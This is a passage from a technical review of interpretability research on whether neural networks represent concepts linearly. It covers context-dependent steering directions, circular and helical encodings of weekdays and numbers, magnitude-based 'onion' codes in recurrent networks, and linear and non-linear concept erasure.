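The direction may have changed its meaning, but a fixed meaning could also produce this result. For example, the direction could stand for "the true answer is yes", with later layers inverting the answer when the model plays a character who says false things. Role and truth would then combine as turn and ownership do in Othello. The model's accuracy fits this explanation, since it answered none of the chakra questions correctly after the chakras conversation, but still answered 36.4% of the consciousness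 questions correctly after the other conversation. Two conversations are too few to settle the matter. A simple further test would be to add the same vector on opposite day, where the effect should also reverse if the meaning is fixed.

### Separating shared from context-specific directions

If a concept's direction does depend on context, researchers can try to estimate the part that stays the same. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, introduce a method, CARE, that sorts training examples into contexts and fits a direction

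$$w_0 + r_z$$

for each context $z$. The shared part $w_0$ is the same everywhere, and the residual $r_z$ is perpendicular to it. Both have length 1, so every context's direction lies exactly 45 degrees from the shared one, which is a fairly strong assumption.

The experiments with CARE covered grammatical number, refusal of harmful requests and toxicity, using four models. For grammatical number, 95% of the singular subjects in training came from simple sentences, and 95% of the plural ones from sentences with a relative clause. One of the tests reversed this pattern, so a direction that encoded sentence structure instead of number would be wrong on nearly every example. The refusal task had a similar design, with direct and disguised requests in place of the two sentence types.

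The table gives results under the reversed pattern. The first number is accuracy at reading the concept. The second is the likelihood of the original continuation divided by that of the opposite one, measured after the intervention. A value below 1 means that the opposite continuation became more likely than the original.

| Task and model | Difference of means | Logistic regression | CARE, shared part | CARE, both parts |
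|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 (layer 10) | 6.0% / 0.31 | 19.2% / 27.8 | 84.5% / 11.2 | 85.9% / 3.71 |
| Number, Ministral-3B | 6.0% / 0.27 | 7.2% / 57.9 | 79.4% / 0.17 | 6.1% / 0.48 |
| Refusal, Gemma-2B | 44.0% / 0.044 | 46.5% / 0.81 | 81.5% / 0.010 | 43.4% / 0.006 |

Across all 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test pattern, CARE read the concept best in 28 and intervened best in 19. The difference of means intervened best in the other 11. In the first two rows, the difference of means misread 94% of the sentences but still changed the verb successfully. Presumably it contained sentence structure as well as number, and shifting the structure had little effect on the choice between "is" and "are". A direction contaminated in this way can therefore fail as a probe and still work for steering. In GPT-2, the shared part read the concept well but steered badly.

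The shared part also generalized to new contexts. For toxic statements about groups absent from training, it gave the highest accuracy of the methods compared in 11 of 15 combinations of group and model setting.

Poor transfer can mean that the direction reflects something irrelevant, or that the network encodes the concept differently in different contexts. Karlekar and colleagues propose distinguishing these by giving each example the residual from the wrong context. If accuracy hardly changes, the shared part carries the concept, and if it drops, the encodings differ. The measure gave the right results on artificial concepts added to real GPT-2 activations. Accuracy barely fell when only the shared direction mattered, and fell a lot when the contexts conflicted. Applying the measure to natural concepts is harder, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

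### Telling the explanations apart

Badly estimated directions have the best support so far, from the answer biases, the disagreement between prompt formats and the artificial activations. Several directions for one concept are plausible where the context changes a lot, though the conversation experiments also allow for a single direction and later layers that switch its effect. Interference must occur to some degree, but its share in the reversals is unclear. The case for a curve is the weakest, because none of these experiments measured whether the right direction changes with the strength of the concept. (A wrong label is a further possibility, since a vector that tracks likely answers instead of correct ones also reverses on some inputs.)

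A better experiment would use texts that express a concept at several known strengths and in several contexts, such as one- to five-star reviews of films, restaurants and books. For each text, the experimenter would write many pairs of versions that differ by one star and little else, then average the differences between their activations to get a direction for that text. The experimenter would then steer each text separately with its own direction, the average direction over all texts, and a direction from another context.

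| Explanation | The texts' own directions | Result of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Badly estimated direction | Similar to each other but not to the original vector | The new average works on nearly every text |
| Several directions | Similar within a context, different between contexts | A direction works in its own context and fails in others |
| Curve | Turn gradually as the number of stars rises | A text's own direction works for small shifts, and larger ones need a curved path |
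| Interference | Similar to each other | The concept changes as intended, with side effects in proportion to the overlap |
| Later layers switch the effect | Similar to each other | Some outputs reverse, and they also reverse when the text itself is edited |

Each text's direction must be an average over many pairs. With only one pair per text, differences unrelated to the concept could make the direction appear to vary between texts even if the network used the same one for all of them.

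## Concepts that need more than one dimension

Most of the experiments so far looked for a single direction per concept. For some concepts, one direction can't be enough because the concept's values don't lie along a line. The usual example is the days of the week.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a network stores the weekdays evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0. Each day is a seventh of a turn, about 51 degrees, further round than the one before, so day $k$ has the coordinates

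$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

An experimenter who wants a vector for "one day later" might subtract Monday from Tuesday, which gives (−0.38, 0.78). But subtracting Thursday from Friday gives (0, −0.87), which points nearly the opposite way. The seven steps go once around the circle and return to Monday, so they sum to zero. A difference of means averages these steps, so it is also zero, and more data wouldn't change that.

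Using the step between one pair of consecutive days for every day doesn't work either. Suppose later layers pick the day whose angle is closest to that of the edited activation. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step then moves Sunday, Monday and Tuesday to the next day, but it leaves Wednesday and Thursday unchanged and moves Friday and Saturday back a day. A badly estimated direction produces the same mixture of successes, failures and reversals.

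The whole circle lies in a plane, though, so replacing an activation's component in that plane with another day's still changes the day. Adding a fixed vector can also set a particular day. Adding 2.3 times Monday's position, (1, 0), for example, turns every other day into Monday. Even "one day later" is linear in the mathematical sense, because rotating the plane by 51 degrees is multiplication by a matrix, although it isn't the addition of a fixed vector.

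### One feature or two

Two dimensions don't always make a two-dimensional concept. Latitude and longitude together fill a plane, but they are more naturally two concepts with one direction each. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* offers a definition that separates the two cases. A feature there is a function $f$ that assigns a point with one or more coordinates to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation $R$ and offset $c$ split it into two parts,

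$$Rf + c = (a, b)$$

whose distribution $p$ meets at least one of two conditions:

- Separable: $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, so the parts are independent. Latitude and longitude are the example.
- Mixture: $p(a, b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1 - w)\,q(a, b)$, where $w$ is between 0 and 1. For a share $w$ of the inputs, $b$ is exactly zero, and the remaining inputs follow another distribution $q$ that doesn't overlap with the first. An example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own axis and only one axis is active at a time.

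A feature is irreducible if no rotation and offset makes it separable or a mixture. A full circle is irreducible. It is not separable, because knowing one coordinate always narrows the other down to at most two values, and it is not a mixture, because no straight line contains more than two of its points. The weekdays are a less clear case because they are seven isolated points. A line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the distribution, so on a strict reading they would be a mixture.

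In practice, Engels and colleagues use two indices to measure how reducible a feature is. The first is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, which is zero for a separable feature. The second is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band. They grouped the features of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by both indices combined. The weekdays ranked 9th, the years of the 20th century 15th and the months 28th, and all three formed circles. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, they inspected about 2,000 clusters by hand and found the weekdays and months again, but no other clear case. They don't know whether such features are rare or whether their method misses them.

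The definition concerns only how activations are distributed, so it can't show that a network uses the circle. GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?", and guessing would get 7 right on average. In an appendix, Engels and colleagues consider an alternative definition based on interventions. They look for the smallest subspace in which activations can be swapped between any two prompts and the network will always give the source prompt's answer. If that subspace has more than one dimension, the representation is multi-dimensional. They didn't make this their main definition because someone has to choose the prompts first, which rules out an automatic search, but it is arguably the better definition for testing a network's behaviour.

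### Moving a day around the circle

The larger models could do the task. With prompts like "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Engels and colleagues then moved the day around the circle as follows:

1. Record the activations at the weekday's token in one layer and keep their first five principal components, which leaves the probe less room to overfit.
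2. Fit a circular probe, a matrix $P$ that turns these five numbers into two, as close as possible to the day's coordinates on the circle.
3. Choose a new day and put the activation at that day's exact point in the probe's plane.
4. Replace everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts, and let the network finish.

If $W$ is the matrix that extracts the principal components and $\bar h$ is the average activation, the new activation is

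$$h' = \bar h + W^\top P^{+}\big(\text{circle}(\text{new day}) - P W \bar h\big)$$

where $P^{+}$, the pseudo-inverse of $P$, converts a change on the circle back into a change in the components. The formula uses only the name of the new day, and no activation from a prompt that contains it. The experiment therefore tests whether a calculated point on a circle can stand in for the day.

They measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the new day, averaged over 294 weekday edits and 1,584 month edits. The evidence was strongest for weekdays. At layer 8 of Mistral, the weekday average was −2.58, or odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer. In the early layers of both models, the intervention had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. In Mistral the effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where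 the network copies the day to the last position.

The circular intervention also usually did better than swapping all five principal components, even though the plane lies inside those five dimensions. This is probably because the five-component swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, so traces of the old day could remain there, while the circular intervention averaged them out.

A plane that came from the autoencoder instead of the probe's training prompts gave similar results. With this plane, the average logit difference was −2.01 at layer 8 and −2.32 at layer 6. The probe is therefore unlikely to have imposed the circle on the data. The circular probe from layer 8 had no effect at layer 6 (0.029), however, so a plane fitted at one layer may not transfer even to a nearby one.

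None of this shows that the network needs both dimensions, since a network could store seven days as seven positions along a line. A second experiment helps with that question. Engels and colleagues moved the activation to 2,100 positions in the plane, at 100 angles and at distances from the centre between 0 and 2, and recorded which day Mistral then favoured. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. If the later layers used only one coordinate, the answers would form parallel stripes across the plane instead. (Whether the positions between two days mean anything in ordinary text is a separate matter, about which *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) is sceptical.)

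The predicted day can depend only on the point's angle even if the later layers are linear. If each day's logit is the inner product of the point with that day's output vector, moving the point directly away from the origin multiplies all seven logits by the same factor, so the same day still has the largest logit.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers seem to need more dimensions than weekdays. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models add whole numbers from 0 to 99, and looked most closely at GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They describe the activation at the token for a number $a$ as

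$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \Big[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T} \;\text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big]$$

where the columns of $C$ are directions. The first term puts the numbers along a line, and each pair of a cosine and a sine puts them around a circle that repeats every $T$ numbers. A line and one circle together make a helix, like a spring, so they call the whole structure a generalized helix. The numbers 37 and 47 have the same last digit and therefore the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. Only the line and the circle with period 100 tell them apart.

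To test whether the network uses this structure, they gave it a sum, such as 12 + 5, and replaced the activation at the first number with the fitted point for another number, such as 37. They then measured how much the logit of the new answer, 42, increased. The table gives GPT-J's average increase at the best layer for three of the six tasks they tried.

| What replaces the activation | $a + b$ | $a - 23$ | $a \times 1.5$ |
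|---|---|---|---|
| The real activation for the new number | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.85 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix produced 86% of the full effect, while a polynomial with the same number of terms produced only 37%. Flexibility alone doesn't explain the helix's success, because a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect. The original helix also worked when fitted to 80% of the numbers and tested on the rest. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that removing the helix's dimensions from the activation hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation. But the helix is probably not the network's complete representation of numbers, since the principal components did better for multiplication,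 integer division and solving a simple equation.

GPT-J has a straight direction for the size of a number. The first principal component of its activations for 0 to 99 is close to a line. But leaving the line out of the helix has little effect on addition, so addition depends mainly on the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that a line is too imprecise for adding. They fitted one that explained 99.7% of the variance in number representations and tried to add by summing positions along it. For answers up to 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. On a circle with period 10, by comparison, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart. A probe that found the straight direction could therefore predict a number's size quite well without capturing most of what the network uses to add.

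They also propose that the network adds by rotation, as if turning the hand of a clock by $a$ and then by $b$. This is supported by the fact that a helix for the sum $a + b$ fits the activations at the last position well. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and the evidence was weaker for Llama-3.1-8B. They suspect that this model can add in other ways because each hidden unit in its feed-forward layers multiplies two signals together.

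### Adding first and converting afterwards

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It doesn't go six steps round the circle of months, which the results above might lead one to expect.

They first located the calculation with distributed alignment search. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they could swap either the starting month or the number of months at the last position, with an interchange accuracy of at least 93%. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the answer instead. A circular probe like the one used on Mistral found the circle at the starting month's token in every layer. At the last position, it didn't reliably find one until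 layers 22 to 25, well after the network had combined the two inputs.

Swaps between different tasks are the most convincing evidence. Feucht and colleagues took the subspace that carries the answer in a question about months and swapped it into a plain addition prompt. The model then wrote the sum, such as 14 for six months after August. It gave different numbers for sums of 3 and 15, although both fall on March in a circle of twelve months. The swap worked in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and the model never wrote a month. The reverse swap also worked. The subspace from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to a question about months, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions.

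The model's mistakes also suggest that it adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum to a month, rather than moving around a circle. With offsets of up to two years, it was right every time the sum of the month's number and the offset was at most 12, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. On a circle, going past December should be no harder than going past June. When the model got a month question wrong, swapping its activations into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so in those cases the addition had worked and the conversion to a month had failed.

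The addition seems to rely on a small part of the layer. Setting 28 of its hidden units (about 0.2%) to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Within a single cycle, accuracy fell from 81% to 37% for months and from 92% to 41% for weekdays.

These units also use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on plain addition, then used them to steer the calendar tasks by setting each angle to the one for a different sum. On average, the answers moved to the intended day, month or hour. However, the new points had to be ten times as far from the centre as the original ones, and the answers to some prompts, such as "three months after January", hardly changed. Later layers probably use other information as well. The weekday results are harder to interpret, because the swaps fit a numbering in which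 Monday is 5, whereas steering worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

Feucht and colleagues' account is compatible with the circular intervention on Mistral and the earlier Llama 3 8B. That intervention changed the day at its own token, before any addition, so the answer should change both if the network later rotates a circle and if it looks up the day's number. The intervention therefore shows that the network reads the day from the plane, but not that the circular arrangement helps with the calculation. They studied only one model, so Mistral might still calculate on its circle of days.

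These results conflict less with those of Kantamneni and Tegmark, who had found mostly the same periods in the same Llama model. In the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 units take the starting point from one of their two signals and the offset from the other, then multiply the two. The outputs of units with the same period add up to a vector at roughly the correct angle. This fits the suspicion that the multiplying units make Llama different from GPT-J.

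### Which version of the hypothesis fails

Whether a circle is "non-linear" depends on what "non-linear" means. An early version of the paper on circles was titled "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear", but after a discussion among interpretability researchers, "Linear" became "One-Dimensionally Linear". Engels and colleagues now accept that their features are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and deny only that one dimension is always enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark, by contrast, call the helix a non-linear manifold. They left all numbers ending in 3 out of one fit, and these numbers still landed roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95, for example.

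The circle formed by the days of the week fits Lee and colleagues' definition of a linearly represented feature, which requires only an accurate linear probe. A probe with seven rows of weights, one for each day's position on an ideal circle, always gives the correct day the highest score, 1 compared with 0.62 for its neighbours. Lee and colleagues nevertheless describe the circle as inherently non-linear and count the helix as another counterexample. Their definition allows several output dimensions, whereas the strong claim allows only one direction per concept.

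The results refute that strong claim for these models, provided that it covers every feature and that "day of the week" counts as one concept. A defender could reply that the seven days are separate concepts with a direction each, and in the worked example each direction steers the answer to its own day. But the seven directions overlap heavily, and treating the days as separate concepts doesn't explain why their directions share a plane or why they come in calendar order. Engels and colleagues also trained small autoencoders on an artificial circle, and one with room for ten directions spread them around the circle, with no natural choice of where to put them. It seems simpler to describe the plane as one feature.

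The finding that Llama adds in base 10 doesn't support the strong claim, because a circle with period 5 or 10 needs two dimensions, just as a circle of weekdays does. Only the circle with period 2 fits on a line, because whole numbers take just two positions on it, one for odd numbers and one for even.

Under the subspace version, all pairs that differ in a concept share one direction, but pairs that differ by "one day later" do not. The measurement version still holds if the probe can have two outputs. The weak claim is also consistent with this result, as it would be with any result.

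Adding and scaling, the property that Olah considers fundamental, survives as well. Engels and colleagues build it into their replacement for the one-dimensional hypothesis, in which an activation is the sum

$$h = \sum_i V_i f_i$$

Each $f_i$ is an irreducible feature with a few coordinates, and the columns of $V_i$ are the directions of its subspace. Different features have nearly perpendicular subspaces. If every $V_i$ has a single column, this is the usual weighted sum of concept directions.

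The circular intervention barely tests this sum, because it replaced everything outside the plane with an average. The swaps in Llama are better evidence, since they left the rest of each activation unchanged and the network still correctly combined the new month with the old number. But the swapped subspaces had 8 to 16 dimensions, so the swaps don't show how few dimensions are enough.

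## Concepts stored in magnitude and interventions that are not linear

A concept represented as a circle or helix still has its own subspace, so an experimenter can replace it without changing the rest of the activation. But a network could also store several items along the same directions, with representations that differ only in magnitude. No subspace would then contain one item without the others.

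### Three coin flips in one number

Suppose a network has to remember three coin flips in order and has only one number to do it with. If each flip $s$ is +1 for heads and −1 for tails, it could store

$$h = s_1 + 0.4\,s_2 + 0.16\,s_3$$

The sign of $h$ gives the first flip, because the other two terms add up to at most 0.56. Subtracting the first term leaves a number whose sign gives the second flip, and subtracting the second term leaves one whose sign gives the third. For example, if $h$ is 1.24, the first flip is heads. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.24, so the second flip is also heads. Subtracting 0.4 then leaves −0.16, so the third is tails.

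Suppose an experimenter wants to copy only the second flip from tails-tails-heads (−1.24) into heads-heads-tails (1.24). The correct result would be heads-tails-tails (0.44). But the only available direction is the line itself, and swapping the component along it gives −1.24, which changes all three flips.

Adding a number can change a single flip, but the size of the shift determines which one.

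| Shift added to 1.24 | New value | Flips it encodes | Flips that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.32 | 1.56 | heads, heads, heads | Third |
| −0.8 | 0.44 | heads, tails, tails | Second |
| −2 | −0.76 | tails, heads, tails | First |
| −2.8 | −1.56 | tails, tails, tails | First and second |

Shifting further in the same direction doesn't represent more of the same concept here, so the code violates Olah's criterion of intensity as scaling. It satisfies the other criterion, composition as addition, because $h$ is a sum. Linear probes also decode it imperfectly. If all eight sequences are equally common, the best single threshold classifies the first flip correctly every time, the second 75% of the time and the third 62.5%.

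With more dimensions, the same trick works for a whole vocabulary. Each token has one vector, and its position in the sequence determines how much the network shrinks that vector before adding it to the total. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, call this an onion representation, because the outer layers must be peeled off to reach the inner ones. Their toy model, with a shrinking factor of 0.4, reached perfect accuracy in all five training runs. Any factor below 0.5 works for the coin flips, since each term is then larger than all the later ones together.

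### Recurrent networks that repeat a sequence

Csordás and colleagues found a code of this kind in networks that nobody had designed to use one. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single vector, the state. The type they trained, the gated recurrent unit, updates its state as

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,u_t$$

where $u_t$ is new content and the gate $z_t$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each dimension. A gate near 0 keeps the old number, and a gate near 1 overwrites it.

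The networks received up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, followed by a marker, and then had to repeat the tokens in order. During repetition, each network's next input was the token it had just output. All information about the sequence had to pass through the network's state at the end of the input, so the researchers intervened there.

They first tested the linear hypothesis that each position has its own subspace. Using a variant of distributed alignment search, they trained a rotation of the state and an assignment of each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then swapped the subspaces for randomly chosen positions between two sequences, and counted a swap as successful only if the network output the whole expected sequence. The swaps worked in the largest networks and failed completely in the smallest.

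They next guessed that the networks store pairs of neighbouring tokens, which would help a network that can look at its last output find the next token. Swapping the subspaces for pairs also worked in medium-sized networks, but still not in the smallest.

The gates suggested a third hypothesis. In a network with 1,024 dimensions, different gates closed sharply at different times, so each position kept some dimensions for itself. In one with 64 dimensions, all the gates closed gradually and together, which would write every token into the same dimensions at a shrinking scale. To test this, the researchers replaced the token at position $j$ by computing

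$$h' = h + s_j \odot \big(e(\text{new}) - e(\text{old})\big), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching numbers. They learned one vector $e$ for each token, and one value of $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ for each dimension. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Dimensions | Repeats the sequence correctly | Swap by position | Swap by pair | Magnitude-based edit |
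|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, the edit succeeded only 21% of the time, so the learned scales matter.

To check whether the swaps had failed because the search for subspaces doesn't work on small networks, Csordás and colleagues trained another set of networks that received blank inputs, instead of their own last output, while repeating the sequence. With 64 dimensions, swaps by pair succeeded 95% of the time in these networks, so the search can evidently find subspaces in a network of this size when they exist.

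The networks with blank inputs solved the task perfectly in 64 dimensions, and a linear probe could read the whole sequence from 89% of their states, so they had enough room for linear storage. This complicates the researchers' suggestion that the onion code arises because a small network lacks that room. Linear storage would need to tell apart about 300 combinations of token and position, whereas the onion needs only 30 directions. The blank inputs took away the feedback a network needs to peel off a token once it has written it, and this feedback seems at least as important as size in explaining why the code arises.

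### What kind of counterexample it is

Csordás and colleagues read the strong version of the hypothesis as claiming that linear encodings are enough to explain how a network works. Their smallest networks contradict this, because no linear account of the state explains how they do the task. Lee and colleagues also list the result among the counterexamples to the strong claim. It is a more serious counterexample than the circle of weekdays, which only requires replacing a line with a plane.

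The probing results agree with the intervention results. In the original 64-dimensional networks, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence from 1% of the states, and a probe with a hidden layer did so from 4%. A probe that repeatedly identified the most prominent token and subtracted it recovered the whole sequence from 97% of the states.

The successful edit is simpler than the term "non-linear" suggests, because for a given position, old token and new token, it adds the same vector to the state whatever the rest of the sequence contains. An experimenter who steered by addition could have found these vectors one by one without noticing anything unusual. The non-linearity appears when an experimenter tries to isolate a position, or to read a token without knowing the ones before it.

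The edit also worked in the large networks, where each position has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues think that the learned scales can imitate gates that close at different times, because each dimension has its own rate of decay. The edit's success alone therefore doesn't show that a network uses an onion. The evidence that the small networks use one is this success combined with the failure of the linear swaps.

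It is unclear how much this matters for language models. An onion representation suits a task in which the network reads items in order, but it would be of little use to a model that has to retrieve any item at any time. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes can occur in transformers, which also fit many features into a limited number of dimensions, but they didn't test this.

### One axis read in two ways

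A small text classifier, built in 2026 as an interpretability puzzle, stores a concept in magnitude more simply. It detects whether a short text mentions each of eight things, including food and countries. In one of its layers, linear probes detected seven of the eight features almost perfectly but scored 0.49 for countries, where 0.5 is chance. A non-linear probe scored 0.99 for countries.

The country feature turned out to share an axis with food. A positive component along this axis means that the text mentions food, and a component close to zero means that it mentions a country. The square of the component predicted countries with a score of 0.98. One can find such a case by fitting a quadratic boundary,

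$$x^\top A x + w^\top x + b = 0$$

and looking at the eigenvectors of $A$, which are the axes along which the boundary curves. Here one axis dominated, and it had a cosine of 0.87 with the food direction.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that texts with neither a country nor food lie at −3 along one direction, those with only a country at −1, those with both at 1 and those with only food at 3. The average position is zero both with and without a country, so the difference of means gives no direction for steering the country feature. Pushing a text with neither feature along the food direction makes the country feature appear after two units and disappear again after six, a side effect that an experimenter who knew only about food would not expect. Removing the component puts every text at zero, where later layers would presumably detect a country in all of them.

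(The example comes from a puzzle, so it doesn't suggest that ordinary networks do this often.)

### Erasing what a linear probe can read

If a network might store a concept non-linearly, one can try to remove all linear information about it and see what the network can still do. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) train a linear probe for a concept, remove the directions it uses from the activations, and train another probe on what remains, repeating this until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label. They tested this on BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Without any erasure, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time, in a setting where it could see the word.

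| Concept erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word prediction after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 36 | 85% | 94% | 94% |

The middle row is the most convincing because removing part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, and performance recovered fully when the researchers supplied the correct labels again and retrained the output layer. In the first row, erasure left only 30 dimensions, which would make almost any model fail. In the last row, erasure did not reduce the model's performance, although a probe had predicted the concept quite well.

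Removing so many directions is unnecessary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. The "if" direction has a short proof. A linear readout's average output on a class equals its output at the class's average activation, so when the classes share the same average activation, the readout has the same average output on each. For any convex measure of error, variation around that average cannot reduce the average error, so the readout does no better than a constant guess.

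To make the averages equal with the smallest possible change, one computes

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\,W\,(x - \bar{x})$$

Here $W$ rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept. Amnesic probing needed to remove 36 directions for the concept "start of a phrase".

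The guarantee covers convex errors such as the one logistic regression minimises, but not every score. Suppose every example without a concept has the value 0, while three quarters of those with it have −1 and the rest have 3. Both groups average 0, so *LEACE* would change nothing. Yet if we pick a random example from each group, the one with the concept has the lower value three times out of four. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about ranking scores in general.

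### What it means when the behaviour survives

If a network's behaviour survives linear erasure of a concept, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept, because it may use a part that linear probes can't detect. In the classifier with the shared axis, texts with and without a country have the same average position, so linear erasure would leave the activations unchanged and the network would still recognise countries.

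In the coin-flip example, by contrast, erasing the second flip destroys all three, because the second flip correlates with $h$ and there is only one direction to remove. Most of the resulting drop in performance comes from losing the other two flips, so the drop makes the network seem to rely more heavily on the second flip than it does.

Real networks retain more than linear probes can read. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. When they erased it from one of the first seven layers, the later probes came within about 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. Later layers had evidently rebuilt the information from something the erasure missed. This may have been information stored non-linearly, but some of it could also have come from the special marker tokens, which the researchers left unedited.

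Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, linearly erased gender from word vectors and BERT activations and found that non-linear classifiers could still recover it with over 99% accuracy. They then tried to erase the remaining information using kernels, which replace the inner product with another measure of similarity. A quadratic kernel, for instance, effectively gives a linear classifier the products of the original numbers as additional inputs, which would be enough to detect the countries on the food axis. Erasure with one kernel protected against classifiers that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover gender. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that complete non-linear erasure remains an open problem.

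Such a recovery doesn't show that the network stores gender non-linearly in any interesting sense. Gender must have been linearly readable before, or there would have been nothing to erase, and a flexible classifier can infer gender from the many other features of a word that the network encodes. The recovery also doesn't show that the network uses the remaining information. Testing that requires a nonlinear intervention.

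### Changing a coordinate that is not a direction

Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, gives the general form. Adding a multiple of a concept direction is the same as rotating the activation so that the direction becomes an axis, adding to that coordinate, and rotating back:

$$h' = W^{-1}\big(Wh + \alpha\, e_1\big)$$

where $e_1$ is 1 in the first coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The non-linear version replaces the rotation with any function $f$ that one can undo:

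$$h' = f^{-1}\big(f(h) + \alpha\, e_1\big)$$

For the food axis, $f$ could return the sign of a text's position and its distance from zero. Adding a country to a text then means reducing the distance from 3 to 1 while keeping the sign. This moves a text without food from −3 to −1 and a text with food from 3 to 1, which are shifts in opposite directions. A fixed steering vector could make only one of these shifts, so its effect would reverse on half of the texts.

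The edit to the recurrent networks has the same form. $f$ splits the state into one vector for each token plus a remainder, and $f^{-1}$ scales the vectors and adds everything back together. The function isn't perfectly reversible, because the probe that splits the state occasionally misidentifies a token.

Kim trained a non-linear map of this kind on two chat models and concludes that a non-linear feature helps to control whether they refuse a request. (Methods that move activations along a fitted curve are another special case, with position along the curve as the coordinate.)

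### A map that can do the network's work

A trained map brings its own problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map may be as complex as one likes, swaps can match almost any network to almost any algorithm that solves the same task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- There are only countably many possible inputs, as with text.
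- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

This is enough, roughly, because the map can act as a lookup table. Since the activations preserve the whole input, the map can identify the two inputs in a swap, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an activation that produces it. The network then only has to output an answer that the map has already computed.

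Sutter and colleagues tested linear maps, and non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks, on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. With linear maps, interchange accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the network had finished using the comparisons between the objects in each pair by then. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, which did not support that conclusion. The most complex map also reached over 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights.

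For the task with Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps scored 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training. The scores of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely, though they too sometimes exceeded it. Sutter and colleagues say this closer match inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but they have no formal argument for that inference.

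Testing on new inputs reveals the problem only if they differ enough from the training data. The maps generally worked on ordinary held-out examples, but accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names that were absent from training.

The theorem also does not cover how hard such a map is to find. One algorithm for the object task, which copies the first object and computes everything else from that copy, stayed at about 50% even with non-linear maps. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small.

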